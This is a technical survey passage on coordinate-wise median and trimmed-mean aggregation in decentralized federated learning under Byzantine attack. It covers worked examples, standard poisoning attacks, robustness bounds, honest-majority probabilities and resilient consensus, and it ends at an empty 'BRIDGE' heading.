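# Coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean in decentralized federated learning under Byzantine attack

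## Training without a server, and the two aggregation rules

Federated learning trains a machine-learning model on data that stay on many separate devices, such as phones, wearables or sensors. The devices exchange only model parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In the original version, which researchers at Google proposed in 2016, a central server coordinates the training. Decentralized federated learning has no server. Each participant, or node, trains its own model, exchanges it with a few other nodes, called its neighbours, and combines the models it receives.

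A server is a single point of failure, and whoever runs it controls the training objective and how models are combined, as *Giskard* (2026) points out. Some networks also have no natural place for a server, because a sensor may reach only the sensors near it. But any participant can send a bad model, and without a server there is no central check on it. Each node has to protect itself through its aggregation rule, the formula it uses to combine models.

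The coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean are two of the simplest aggregation rules for protecting against Byzantine attack. Both treat one parameter at a time and discard extreme values. They come from research on training with a server but are still used without one. For example, *FedSharp* (Sinha, Farajzadeh and colleagues, 2026) screens incoming models by how they deviate from the coordinate-wise median.

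### One round of training

With a server, a training round has three steps. The server sends out its current model (model distributing), the participants train it further on their own data (local training), and the server combines the results into the next global model (global aggregation). These terms come from *Federated Learning* (Gafni, Shlezinger and colleagues, 2021).

He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip*, write the round without a server as two formulas. Node $i$ begins round $t$ with a model $x_i^t$, a list of $d$ parameters, and first takes a training step:

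$$x_i^{t+1/2} = x_i^t - \eta\, g_i(x_i^t)$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient, the direction in which the error on a random batch of node $i$'s data rises fastest, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The node then sends the result to its neighbours, receives theirs, and applies its aggregation rule to the whole collection:

$$x_i^{t+1} = \mathrm{AGG}_i\big(\{x_k^{t+1/2} : k \text{ is } i \text{ or a neighbour of } i\}\big)$$

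Let $K$ be the number of models that a node combines in one round, and $f$ the number of those that come from attackers. Papers differ on whether $K$ includes the node's own model, and a difference of one model matters when $K$ is small. He and colleagues include the node's own model, whereas *Byzantine-Robust Aggregation for Securing Decentralized Federated Learning* (Cajaraville-Aboy, Fernández-Vilas and colleagues, 2024) sets the parameters of its rules for the eight models that a node receives.

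Without a server, nodes start each round from different models, so the $K$ values include any differences left from earlier rounds as well as those from the current round of training. With a server, all participants start from the same model, and honest results differ only by one round of training.

The other change is that each node receives models only from its neighbours. Cajaraville-Aboy and colleagues use 20 participants, two of them malicious. A server would receive all 20 models, 10% of them bad. In the decentralized version each node has eight neighbours, so a node next to both attackers receives two bad models out of eight, or 25%. The share of attackers in the whole network is therefore a poor guide to the risk to any one node. Both rules need a local honest majority, meaning that more than half of the models a node combines must come from honest nodes.

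Without a server, attackers can gain by choosing their position in the network. Gabrielli and Tolomei (2026), in *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, treat the server as the special case in which every participant is one step away from every other. Position is irrelevant in that case, because an update that gets past the server reaches everyone in one round. In a sparse network, a bad update has to pass through several aggregations to reach distant nodes, so the damage depends on where it starts.

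### Byzantine nodes and the plain average

A Byzantine node may send anything. The name comes from a 1982 computer science problem in which the generals of a Byzantine army must agree on a plan while traitors among them send misleading messages. The usual model is deliberately pessimistic and assumes that Byzantine nodes have access to the data, model and algorithm of every honest node, collude, and can send different models to different neighbours. They cannot directly change an honest node's model or tamper with messages between honest nodes. The definition also covers nodes that malfunction without malicious intent.

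One such node is enough to defeat a plain average. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, prove this in one line. Suppose the attacker wants the average of $K$ models to equal some model $u$. It sends

$$K u - (\text{the sum of the other } K-1 \text{ models})$$

The honest models cancel, so the average is exactly $u$. If four honest nodes hold the values 1.0, 0.8, 1.3 and 1.1 for some parameter, their sum is 4.2, and an attacker who wants the average of all five values to be −10 sends −54.2. Unequal weights do not prevent this, because the same cancellation works for any fixed weighted sum in which the attacker's weight is not zero.

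A value like −54.2 is easy to spot, and an attacker must know the other models to compute it. Without a server, an attacker needs neither an extreme value nor that knowledge. Yang, Gang and Bajwa (2019), in *Adversary-resilient Distributed and Decentralized Statistical Inference and Machine Learning*, describe a "lazy" attacker that sends the same model $w'$ in every round. Because the honest nodes keep averaging and $w'$ never changes, they all eventually converge to $w'$. If two attackers each keep sending a different model, the honest nodes never agree on one.

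### The two rules

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, gave the definitions that most later work uses. Take one parameter, number $k$, and sort its $K$ values from smallest to largest: $x_k^{(1)} \le x_k^{(2)} \le \dots \le x_k^{(K)}$. The coordinate-wise median is the middle value,

$$\mathrm{med}_k = x_k^{((K+1)/2)} \quad \text{for odd } K,$$

and by the usual convention the average of the two middle values when $K$ is even. The trimmed mean drops the $b$ smallest and $b$ largest values and averages the rest:

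$$\mathrm{trmean}_k = \frac{1}{K-2b} \sum_{j=b+1}^{K-b} x_k^{(j)}$$

The node repeats this for each of the $d$ parameters. With $b = 0$ the trimmed mean is the plain average, and with the largest possible $b$ it is the median. A node that combines three models can choose only the average ($b = 0$) or the median ($b = 1$).

The table shows both rules applied to five invented models with three parameters each. Model E is malicious, and the trimmed mean uses $b = 1$.

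| | Parameter 1 | Parameter 2 | Parameter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (honest) | 1.0 | 0.4 | 2.2 |
| B (honest) | 0.8 | −0.3 | 2.8 |
| C (honest) | 1.3 | −0.5 | 2.0 |
| D (honest) | 1.1 | 0.2 | 2.6 |
| E (malicious) | −50 | −0.6 | 2.3 |
| Average of A to D only | 1.05 | −0.05 | 2.40 |
| Plain average of all five | −9.16 | −0.16 | 2.38 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 1.0 | −0.3 | 2.3 |
| Trimmed mean, $b = 1$ | 0.97 | −0.20 | 2.37 |

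Parameter 1 contains the kind of outlier the two rules are designed to handle. The value −50 pulls the plain average far from the other four values but hardly affects the median or the trimmed mean. The trimmed mean sorts the values (−50, 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3), drops the lowest and highest, and averages the remaining three to get 0.97.

Both rules do less well on parameter 2, where E's value is only just below the lowest honest one. The trimmed mean drops E's value, but it also drops the honest 0.4 at the other end, which gives −0.20. The median gives −0.3. Both results are further from the honest average of −0.05 than the plain average is. An attacker can thus distort the result with a value that the rule discards, because adding that value changes which honest values are in the middle.

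For parameter 3, the median is E's value. This does little harm because 2.3 is an ordinary value here, but it shows that neither rule identifies attackers. The full median model is (1.0, −0.3, 2.3), which combines values from A, B and E into a model that no node trained.

If fewer than half of the $K$ values are malicious, the median lies between the smallest and largest honest values. The trimmed mean also lies in this range if $b$ is at least $f$. Error bounds are needed to determine how far either result can be from the honest average.

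### Choosing how much to trim

The trimmed mean works only if $b$ is chosen well, and no node knows how many of its neighbours are malicious. The median needs no such estimate, as *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018) notes. Suppose we add a second attacker to the table, who also sends −50 for parameter 1. With $b$ still at 1, one of the two bad values remains after trimming, and the trimmed mean falls to −11.8. The median of the six values is 0.9. A large $b$ is safer, but each increase of 1 in $b$ discards two more values, most of them honest.

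Many papers state the amount as a trim rate $\beta$, a fraction of $K$, so that $b = \beta K$. This is harmless with a server and hundreds of participants, but with few neighbours $\beta K$ is often not a whole number, and the rule the node applies then depends on how it rounds. Cajaraville-Aboy and colleagues set $\beta = 0.1$. For a server with 20 participants that gives $b = 2$, the number of attackers. For a node with eight received models it gives 0.8, which the node can round up to get a trimmed mean with $b = 1$ or down to get a plain average with no protection.

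The name "trimmed mean" is also ambiguous. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) lists three rules that go by it. One is the rule above. The other two average the values nearest to the median, using $K - f$ of them in one version and $K - 2f$ in the other. The results can differ a good deal. For parameter 2 in the table, the three values nearest to the median are −0.3, −0.5 and −0.6, which include the malicious value and average −0.47, whereas ordinary trimming gives −0.20. The paper's experiments use the $K - 2f$ version, so its figures for "trimmed mean" do not carry over directly to the rule of Yin and colleagues.

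### Common attacks

Experiments mostly use the same few attacks. In a noise attack, a Byzantine node adds random numbers to its model before sending it. In sign flipping, it multiplies every parameter by −1. In label flipping, it follows the protocol but trains on wrong labels, for instance with pictures of the digit 0 labeled 9 and pictures of 1 labeled 8. "A Little Is Enough" (ALIE), by Baruch and colleagues, moves each parameter away from the honest average by a modest multiple of the honest standard deviation, so that the malicious values are hard to tell from honest ones. Inner-product manipulation (IPM), from *Fall of Empires* (2019), sends $-\varepsilon$ times the honest average, where the attacker chooses $\varepsilon > 0$.

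These attacks require different amounts of information. For noise and the two kinds of flipping, the attacker needs only its own model and data. IPM requires the honest average, or a good estimate of it. ALIE requires the average and the spread, though Baruch and colleagues show that attackers can estimate both from the data of the nodes they control, provided all nodes hold similar data. In their worked example, 24 of the 50 participants are attackers, and they can move each parameter by up to 1.75 standard deviations. E's value for parameter 2 in the table resembles this attack because it is about one and a half standard deviations below the honest average.

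ALIE and IPM both come from work on training with a server. *Fall of Empires* applies IPM to gradients, where a minus sign turns a step that lowers the loss into one that raises it. Cajaraville-Aboy and colleagues apply the same formula to whole models, with $\varepsilon$ at 0.5 and at 100, which reverses the model itself rather than a training step.

### How nodes come to agree

A server produces one model. A decentralized network produces as many as it has nodes, and it needs some process that draws them together. The basic one is gossip averaging, in which each node repeatedly replaces its model by a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' models:

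$$x_i^{t+1} = \sum_j W_{ij}\, x_j^t$$

$W_{ij}$ is the weight that node $i$ gives to node $j$'s model, and it is zero if the two nodes are not connected. A common choice, which Gabrielli and Tolomei use, gives each link the weight $1/(1 + \max(d_i, d_j))$, where $d_i$ is the number of neighbours of node $i$. Each node gives the remaining weight to its own model. The weights are then symmetric and add up to 1 for each node, so averaging leaves the mean of all models in the network unchanged. If no node is Byzantine and the network is connected, repeated averaging brings every node's model to that mean.

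Consensus distance measures how far the nodes still are from agreement. It is the average squared distance of the honest models from their common mean $\bar{x}$:

$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i \in H} \lVert x_i - \bar{x} \rVert^2$$

where $H$ is the set of honest nodes. How quickly gossip averaging reduces it depends on the spectral gap $\gamma$. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Gossip*, define this as $1 - |\mu_2|$, where $\mu_2$ is the second-largest eigenvalue of the weight matrix $W$ in absolute size. After $t$ rounds without attackers, the consensus distance is at most $(1-\gamma)^{2t}$ times its starting value. A network in which all nodes are connected and weigh each other equally has $\gamma = 1$ and agrees in one round. A network in two separate pieces has $\gamma = 0$.

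The formula guarantees much faster consensus when each node has more neighbours. If 20 nodes sit on a ring and each exchanges models with the two next to it, the weights above give a $\gamma$ of about 0.03, and the consensus distance is guaranteed to fall a hundredfold after 70 rounds. If each node exchanges models with the nearest eight, as in the network of Cajaraville-Aboy and colleagues, $\gamma$ is about 0.30 and 7 rounds are enough.

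These figures hold for gossip averaging but not for the median or the trimmed mean. Under those two rules, the effective weights change between rounds and between parameters, depending on which values lie in the middle, so no fixed matrix $W$ describes them. The rules are also not guaranteed to preserve the network's mean. Yang and colleagues conclude that this kind of screening can bring honest nodes to a common value but cannot guarantee that this value is the true average.

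Agreement is harder when the nodes hold different kinds of data. Data are IID (independent and identically distributed) when every node's examples are drawn independently from the same distribution, and heterogeneous when the distributions differ, as with phones whose owners write about different things. He and colleagues measure heterogeneity by $\zeta^2$, an upper bound on the average squared difference between an honest node's expected gradient and the mean of all honest nodes' expected gradients, computed at the same model. Heterogeneity is a problem for both rules because honest nodes may have extreme values. If only one node in a neighbourhood has pictures of the digit 7, the parameters that help to recognise a 7 may have extreme values in its model, and the rules discard them.

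The effect of network topology also depends on data heterogeneity. According to *Improved Convergence Analysis of Topology Dependence in Decentralized SGD* (2026), even a sparse ring slows ordinary decentralized training very little when nodes hold nearly the same data, but a slowdown that depends on the spectral gap seems unavoidable when their data differ.

### Three meanings of slow convergence

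Papers complain of "slow convergence" under both rules, but they use the phrase for three different things, with different causes and different remedies.

It can mean slow learning, in which honest nodes need many rounds to reach a given accuracy on test data. A curve of accuracy against rounds shows this. The speed depends on the learning rate, the difficulty of the task and how much honest information the rule discards. A system with a server can also learn slowly.

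It can also mean slow agreement, where the consensus distance falls only gradually, whatever the accuracy. This occurs only in training without a server. *Decentralized gradient methods* (2020) separates the two in its bound on the error of ordinary decentralized training, without attackers. Two of the bound's four terms also appear in the analysis of training with a server. The other two come from the need to agree and shrink as the spectral gap grows. *Topology-aware Generalization of Decentralized SGD* (2022) finds that keeping the consensus distance small also helps models do well on new data, more so early in training than late.

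The remaining meaning is an error floor, which strictly speaking is not slowness, because the error persists however long training continues. He and colleagues prove that training with their own rule, ClippedGossip, reaches only a neighbourhood of a solution. This neighbourhood grows with the attackers' weight and with $\zeta^2$, and shrinks as the spectral gap increases.

A system can have any one of these problems without the others. Under plain averaging, the lazy attacker makes all nodes agree completely on a worthless model. Neural networks with quite different parameters can classify equally well, so nodes may all be accurate even though their models' parameters stay far apart. Slow learning and an error floor are the hardest to tell apart in practice, because in both cases the accuracy curve has not reached the top when the experiment ends. Cajaraville-Aboy and colleagues stop their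 runs after 10 rounds, and Sinha and colleagues stop theirs after 500.

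## Proofs about a single aggregation: how far attackers can move the result

A counting argument shows that, with a local honest majority, both rules keep each parameter between the smallest and largest honest values, however extreme the attack. For the trimmed mean, this holds as long as $b$ is at least $f$.

### Why the result stays among the honest values

Start with the trimmed mean of $K$ values for one parameter, $f$ of them Byzantine, with $b \ge f$.

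1. Pick any value $v$ that survives. The $b$ values dropped at the bottom are all at or below $v$. Counting $v$ itself, at least $b+1$ values are at or below $v$.
2. At most $f$ of these are Byzantine, and $f \le b$, so at least one is honest. Hence $v$ is no smaller than the smallest honest value.
3. The same count from the top shows that $v$ is no larger than the largest honest value.
4. Every surviving value lies in the honest range, so their average does too.

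The median is the trimmed mean with the largest possible $b$, which is $(K-1)/2$ for odd $K$ and $K/2-1$ for even $K$. A local honest majority means $f < K/2$, which is equivalent to $f \le b$ for this $b$ because $f$ is a whole number. The four steps therefore also apply to the median.

This argument doesn't depend on the size of a malicious value. Values of −50 and −50 million take the same place in the sorted list and give the same result, so crude attacks with huge numbers fail.

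By counting more carefully, Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Phocas*, prove a narrower range. If a trimmed mean keeps the $j$-th smallest of all the values, that value lies between the $(j-f)$-th and the $j$-th smallest honest values. Take $K = 8$ and $f = 2$, with honest values $h_1 \le \dots \le h_6$. The median of the honest values alone is halfway between $h_3$ and $h_4$. Two attackers can raise the median at most to halfway between $h_4$ and $h_5$, which they do by both sending very large values. With $b = 2$, they can raise the trimmed mean at most to the average of $h_3$ to $h_6$.

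### The breakdown point

The breakdown point of a rule is the smallest share of bad values that lets attackers move the result as far as they like. For the plain average, a single bad value is enough. The trimmed mean withstands $b$ bad values out of $K$. With one more, the attackers can all send the same enormous number, and at least one copy remains after trimming. The median withstands any number of bad values below half.

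*Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) shows that no rule for combining models on a server can tolerate attackers who make up half or more of the participants. Suppose four of eight participants send the value 0 for some parameter and the other four send 1. The rule should return 0 if the first four are honest and 1 if the other four are, since the honest participants all agree in either case. But the rule receives the same input in both cases, so it can't return the right value in both.

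In decentralized learning, a node has a slight advantage over a server because it can trust its own model. Allouah and colleagues note that some peer-to-peer methods compare incoming models with the node's own, which a server cannot do. The median and the trimmed mean don't use this advantage, because they either treat the node's own model as one value among $K$ or leave it out.

### What the honest range leaves open

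A result inside the honest range can still be far from the honest average. In an example from Allouah and colleagues, three honest nodes have the value −1 and three have the value 1, so the honest average is 0. Two attackers send 1. Five of the eight values are then 1, so the median is 1, at the edge of the honest range. The trimmed mean with $b = 2$ gives 0.5. There is no outlier to detect, because three honest nodes also sent 1. Inner-product manipulation also exploits the room to move the result within the honest range, using it to turn the result against the honest direction.

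The result also may not resemble any honest model, even without an attacker. Take three honest models with three parameters each, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Their coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0). The parameters of each honest model add up to 1, as do the parameters of their plain average, but the median's parameters add up to 0. The guarantee confines the result to a box whose sides are the ranges of the honest values, and parts of that box can be far from every honest model.

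### Error rates with a server

To say how far from the right answer training ends up, one has to assume something about the honest values. Yin and colleagues assume that a server combines gradients from $K$ participants, each with $n$ training examples from the same distribution. A share $\alpha = f/K$ of the participants is Byzantine. The loss is strongly convex, meaning roughly bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. After enough rounds, the distance between the trained model and the best possible one is at most of the order

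$$\text{median: } \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt n} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nK}} + \frac{1}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{trimmed mean: } \frac{\beta}{\sqrt n} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nK}}$$

where the trim rate $\beta$ must be at least $\alpha$. These expressions leave out constants, logarithms and the number of parameters $d$.

The random error in one participant's gradient, computed from $n$ examples, is of order $1/\sqrt n$, and attackers can bias the result by a fraction $\alpha$ of that. The term $1/\sqrt{nK}$ is the usual error of an estimate from all $nK$ examples, so it would remain even without attackers. Yin and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can have an error of smaller order than $\alpha/\sqrt n + 1/\sqrt{nK}$. The trimmed mean reaches this limit if $\beta$ is a fixed multiple of $\alpha$.

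The median's extra $1/n$ term comes from skewness. In a skewed distribution the median differs from the mean, and the rule estimates the median when training is meant to use the mean. Averaging over $n$ examples makes each gradient more symmetric, but not completely. Suppose each participant reports the average of $n$ draws from an exponential distribution with mean 1. The median of such a report is 0.693 for $n = 1$, 0.967 for $n = 10$ and 0.997 for $n = 100$, so its gap from the mean shrinks roughly as $1/(3n)$. Adding participants does not shrink this gap, because all the honest reports are skewed the same way.

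This term exceeds $1/\sqrt{nK}$ only if $n$ is smaller than $K$, which can happen with a server and thousands of phones but is unlikely with eight neighbours. For $n = 1000$, $K = 8$ and $\alpha = 0.25$, the three terms are about 0.008, 0.011 and 0.001. Leaving constants aside, the small number of models adds more error here than the attackers do, and skewness adds very little.

Such figures are only a rough guide, because the theorem for the median has a condition that a node with eight neighbours cannot realistically meet:

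$$\alpha + \sqrt{\frac{d \log(1 + nK\hat L D)}{K(1-\alpha)}} + 0.4748\,\frac{S}{\sqrt n} < \frac12$$

$S$ bounds the skewness, $\hat L$ measures how quickly gradients change, and $D$ is the diameter of the set of allowed models. With $\alpha = 0.25$, the square root must be below 0.25, so $K$ must be more than 21 times $d$ times the logarithm. Eight models are too few even if $d = 1$, unless the logarithm is unusually small, and a neural network with a million parameters would need hundreds of millions of participants. The theorem for the trimmed mean has no such condition, but its error bound grows in proportion to $d$. It also requires extreme gradients to be exponentially rare, whereas the theorem for the median requires only that their variance and skewness be bounded.

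Yin and colleagues also trained a small neural network on MNIST (images of handwritten digits) with ten participants, one of which flipped its labels. Plain averaging reached 94.3% accuracy without the attacker and 77.3% with it. Under attack, the median reached 87.4% and the trimmed mean 90.7%. Each participant held 6,000 images, so the $1/n$ term is unlikely to explain the median's lower score. More likely, the median scored lower because it uses only the middle two of ten values, while the trimmed mean averaged eight.

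### A bound that holds for any K

Allouah and colleagues take another approach, which makes no assumption about how the honest values are distributed. They call an aggregation rule $F$ $(f,\kappa)$-robust if, for any $K$ models and any set $S$ of $K-f$ of them,

$$\lVert F(x_1,\dots,x_K) - \bar x_S \rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{\kappa}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S} \lVert x_i - \bar x_S\rVert^2$$

where $\bar x_S$ is the average of the models in $S$. Since $S$ can be the honest set, the squared distance from the honest average is at most $\kappa$ times the variance of the honest models. A smaller $\kappa$ is better. They prove

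$$\kappa_{\text{trimmed}} = \frac{6f}{K-2f}\left(1+\frac{f}{K-2f}\right), \qquad \kappa_{\text{median}} = 4\left(1+\frac{f}{K-2f}\right)^2,$$

with $b = f$ for the trimmed mean, and show that no rule can have a $\kappa$ below $f/(K-2f)$. For a node that combines eight models, the figures are:

| Byzantine models $f$ (of 8) | Trimmed mean, proved $\kappa$ | Median, proved $\kappa$ | Lower bound for any rule | Median, exact worst case |
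|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.17 | 5.44 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 9 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 22.5 | 25 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

With two attackers, the proved constants allow the trimmed mean to be 2.1 honest standard deviations from the honest average, and the median 3.

These constants have the right order of magnitude but are loose. For $f = 3$ the two rules are identical, since both average the middle two of eight values, yet their constants differ. The exact worst case follows from the counting argument. Attackers can raise the trimmed mean at most to the average of the $K-2f$ largest honest values. The average of a fraction $p$ of a set of values differs from the average of the whole set by at most $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ standard deviations. With $p = (K-2f)/(K-f)$, this gives $\kappa = f/(K-2f)$. This equals the lower bound, so in the worst case no rule beats a trimmed mean with $b = f$. For the median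 with $f = 2$, the result is at most the average of the top three of six honest values, so $p = 1/2$ and $\kappa = 1$. The example with the values −1 and 1 reaches this limit.

The looseness matters when $K$ is small. A node that ignored its neighbours and kept its own model would satisfy the same inequality with $\kappa = K-f-1$, which is 5 for $K = 8$ and $f = 2$. Because 9 is larger than 5, the proved constant does not establish that taking the median gets a node closer to the honest average than keeping its own model, although the exact value of 1 does.

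The constant $\kappa$ also determines an error floor. For training with a server and exact gradients, Allouah and colleagues prove that the squared length of the gradient falls to at most $4\kappa\zeta^2$, where $\zeta^2$ is the measure of data heterogeneity introduced above, plus a term that shrinks as one over the number of rounds. With two attackers among eight, the exact values of $\kappa$ make the first term $2\zeta^2$ for the trimmed mean and $4\zeta^2$ for the median. If $\zeta$ is zero, all honest gradients are equal, so the honest range is a single point and both rules return it exactly.

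As the attackers' share falls towards zero, so does the trimmed mean's floor, but the median's $\kappa$ is never below 1/3 with even one attacker. This is because the median of heterogeneous values can be far from their mean whatever the attackers do. Nearest-neighbour mixing, the main proposal of *Fixing by Mixing*, removes this disadvantage by averaging each model with similar ones before aggregation.

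### Where the number of parameters comes in

The number of parameters $d$ does not appear in $\kappa$. The squared error in each parameter is at most $\kappa$ times that parameter's variance across honest nodes, so the total squared error is at most $\kappa$ times the total variance.

The total variance, however, grows with $d$. Suppose a model has a million parameters, each with an honest standard deviation of $\sigma$. With $\kappa = 0.5$, attackers can shift each parameter by up to $0.71\sigma$, which moves the whole model by up to $707\sigma$. An honest model is typically even further from the average, at about $1000\sigma$. But honest random errors point in different directions and partly cancel over nodes and rounds, whereas attackers can push the same way every time.

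With $d$ put back in, the rates look worse. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, give these bounds on the error of the combined gradient, again without constants and logarithms:

| Rule | Error of the combined gradient |
|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | $\alpha\sqrt d/\sqrt n + d/\sqrt{nK} + \sqrt d/n$ |
| Trimmed mean | $\alpha d/\sqrt n + d/\sqrt{nK}$ |
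| Iterative filtering | $\sqrt\alpha/\sqrt n + \sqrt d/\sqrt{nK}$ |
| Lower bound for any algorithm | $\alpha/\sqrt n + \sqrt d/\sqrt{nK}$ |

Iterative filtering examines whole gradients and removes those that are outliers in some direction, even if no single parameter looks unusual. Its attack term does not grow with $d$, so it has the better bound for large models. For small $d$, the two coordinate-wise rules have the better bound because $\alpha$ is smaller than $\sqrt\alpha$.

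Part of the growth with $d$ comes from the method of proof. Participants reuse the same data in every round, and attackers know those data, so the bound has to hold for all possible models at once. Xie and colleagues assume fresh examples in each round instead. They bound the trimmed mean's expected squared error by

$$\frac{2(b+1)(K-f)}{(K-b-f)^2}\,V$$

where $V$ bounds the total variance of one honest gradient. The number of parameters enters only through $V$. For $K = 8$ and $b = f = 2$ the bound is $2.25V$, which is worse than the $V$ that a node gets from its own gradient alone. For $K = 50$ and $b = f = 10$ it is $0.98V$. This bound, too, does not show that a node with few neighbours gains from combining gradients.

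Better rates are possible if most parameters are known to be zero. Wang, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Learning Revisited*, study linear models in which only $s$ of the $d$ parameters are nonzero, again with a central machine. For the trimmed mean, $s\log d$ replaces $d$, and the error is of order $\sqrt{s \log d/(nK)} + \beta\sqrt{s\log d/n}$. With $s = 100$ and a million parameters, $s \log d$ is about 1,400. The median's error again has an additional term, $\sqrt s/n$. These results do not carry over to ordinary neural networks, which are neither linear nor sparse in this sense.

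### How often a node loses its honest majority

All these guarantees require $f < K/2$ at each honest node separately, and with few neighbours this condition can fail by chance.

Take 100 nodes, 20 of them Byzantine, and let each honest node receive models from $K$ neighbours picked at random from the other 99. The probability that at least half of them are Byzantine is

$$\sum_{i \ge K/2} \binom{20}{i}\binom{79}{K-i} \Big/ \binom{99}{K}$$

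Attackers who control exactly half the values can move the median without limit. With four honest and four malicious values, the median is halfway between the two middle values, and the attackers can make one of those as large as they like.

| Models received, $K$ | Chance for one honest node | Expected number among 80 honest nodes | Chance that at least one honest node is affected |
|---|---|---|---|
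| 8 | 5.0% | 4.0 | 98% |
| 20 | 0.07% | 0.06 | 5.5% |
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column assumes that nodes pick their neighbours independently. With 50 neighbours a loss is impossible, since it would take 25 Byzantine nodes and there are only 20. With eight, a loss is almost certain somewhere in the network, even though 80% of nodes are honest, because the share of attackers varies from one random set of neighbours to another. Among $K$ random neighbours, this share has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{0.2 \times 0.8/K}$, or 14 percentage points for $K = 8$ and 9 for $K = 20$.

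If the node includes its own model, it combines nine models instead of eight, and attackers must supply five of them instead of four. This lowers the risk from 5.0% to 0.8%.

The trimmed mean fails with fewer attackers than the median does, unless $b$ is at its maximum. With eight received models, that maximum is $b = 3$, and the trimmed mean is then the median. The number of attackers exceeds $b$ at 51% of honest nodes for $b = 1$, 20% for $b = 2$ and 5.0% for $b = 3$. More neighbours help little if $b is only just above the expected number of attackers. With 20 neighbours, 18% of honest nodes still face more than $b$ attackers when $b = 5$, compared with 0.4% when $b = 8$.

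Assuming that attackers are placed at random is also optimistic. Attackers who can choose their positions can overwhelm a node with eight neighbours by taking four of those neighbouring positions, whether the network has 100 nodes or 10,000. The harm an overwhelmed node does to the rest of the network depends on how the nodes are connected.

### When participants come and go

A node with a safe set of neighbours can temporarily lose its honest majority if some of them are offline. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (Maric and Abbas, 2026) analyses the same effect for a server whose participants, such as satellites, connect only some of the time. In its example, 30 of 200 participants are Byzantine and each takes part in a round with probability 2%, so about four are active at a time. In 21% of rounds with any participants,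 at least a third of the active ones are Byzantine. That threshold is stricter than the median and trimmed mean need, and with a threshold of one half the same formula gives about 10%.

If a node loses its honest majority with probability $P$ in each round, independently, the chance of at least one loss in $W$ rounds is $1-(1-P)^W$. For a node that picks eight new neighbours from the 100-node network in every round, that chance is over 99% after 100 rounds. With 20 neighbours it is 7% after 100 rounds and 51% after 1,000. In a fixed network, the same nodes, about four of them, face a Byzantine majority in every round, and the others never do. Real participation lies between these two cases, since satellite orbits or daily routines make successive rounds similar.

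Maric and Abbas stress that losing the majority once does not mean that training fails. In their simulations of the median under sign flipping, the squared parameter error fell below 0.001 when 30% of the 200 participants were active, but levelled off near 0.01 when 3% were. Noise could also explain this gap, because a median of six values is much noisier than a median of 60, even if all the values come from honest participants.

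Skipping every round with fewer than eight participants removed the sudden jumps in error but slowed training. Storing updates until eight had arrived avoided most of the delay. Rounds with eight participants are still not always safe, because when 15% of the population is Byzantine, eight random participants include four or more attackers about 2% of the time.

Attackers can also increase their share of the active nodes by always staying online. If 20 Byzantine nodes out of 100 are always active and the 80 honest ones are active only a quarter of the time, on average half of the active nodes are Byzantine. The same can happen within one neighbourhood. Suppose a node has two Byzantine neighbours that are always online and six honest ones that are each online half the time. In 34% of rounds, honest models are not a majority of those the node receives. This falls to 11% if the node counts its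 own model.

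## Proofs about the whole network: when honest nodes agree, and how fast

A local honest majority keeps each node's result among the honest values, but it does not make the nodes agree. If half the honest nodes hold 0 and the other half 1, every node can keep its value forever and still satisfy that guarantee. Whether the nodes end up with one model depends on which nodes are neighbours. Control engineers studied this question before machine-learning researchers did.

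### Trimming in resilient consensus

In resilient consensus, each node starts with a single number, and the honest nodes must converge to a common value despite misbehaving ones. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, designed a protocol for this that uses only local information. Suppose at most $f$ of each honest node's neighbours are Byzantine. In every round, a node drops the $f$ largest of its neighbours' values above its own and the $f$ smallest of those below. If either side has fewer than $f$ values, it drops all the values on that side. It then takes a weighted average of its own value and those that remain.

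*Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012) shows that nodes using the trimmed mean can fail to agree even in a well-connected network without attackers. Suppose there are two groups of ten nodes, and each node exchanges values with the other nine in its group and with one partner in the other group. Everyone in group A holds 0, everyone in group B holds 1, and $f = 1$. A node in A receives nine 0s and one 1, drops the 1 and stays at 0. Its partner likewise drops the only 0 it receives and stays at 1. The two groups therefore never agree, although ten nodes would have to be removed to split the network. The median gets stuck in the same way. Gossip averaging, by contrast, would reduce the consensus distance a hundredfold in 12 rounds.

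A property called robustness rules out such a stalemate. A network is $r$-robust if, for any two nonempty, disjoint groups of nodes, at least one group contains a node with $r$ or more neighbours outside its own group. The trimming protocol brings all honest nodes to a common value if the network is $(2f+1)$-robust. In the example, $f=1$, so this guarantee requires a 3-robust network, but the network is not 2-robust because no node has more than one neighbour outside its group.

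Eight neighbours per node may also be too few. Suppose 20 nodes form a ring and each is linked to its nearest eight. If the ring is divided into two arcs of ten, no node has more than four neighbours outside its arc, so the network is not 5-robust. The theorem therefore does not cover two attackers per neighbourhood, even though two out of eight is well short of a majority.

Checking robustness is hard in general, as *Resilient Consensus Through Event-based Communication* (2018) notes, because it involves comparing groups of nodes. For 20 nodes there are about 1.7 billion pairs of groups, and for 50 nodes about $4 \times 10^{23}$. A finer property, $(r,s)$-robustness, also counts the nodes with $r$ neighbours outside their group. The two groups together must contain at least $s$ such nodes, unless every node in one of the groups qualifies. *Formally verified asymptotic consensus in robust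 networks* (2022) formalizes this definition in the proof assistant Coq.

### BRIDGE

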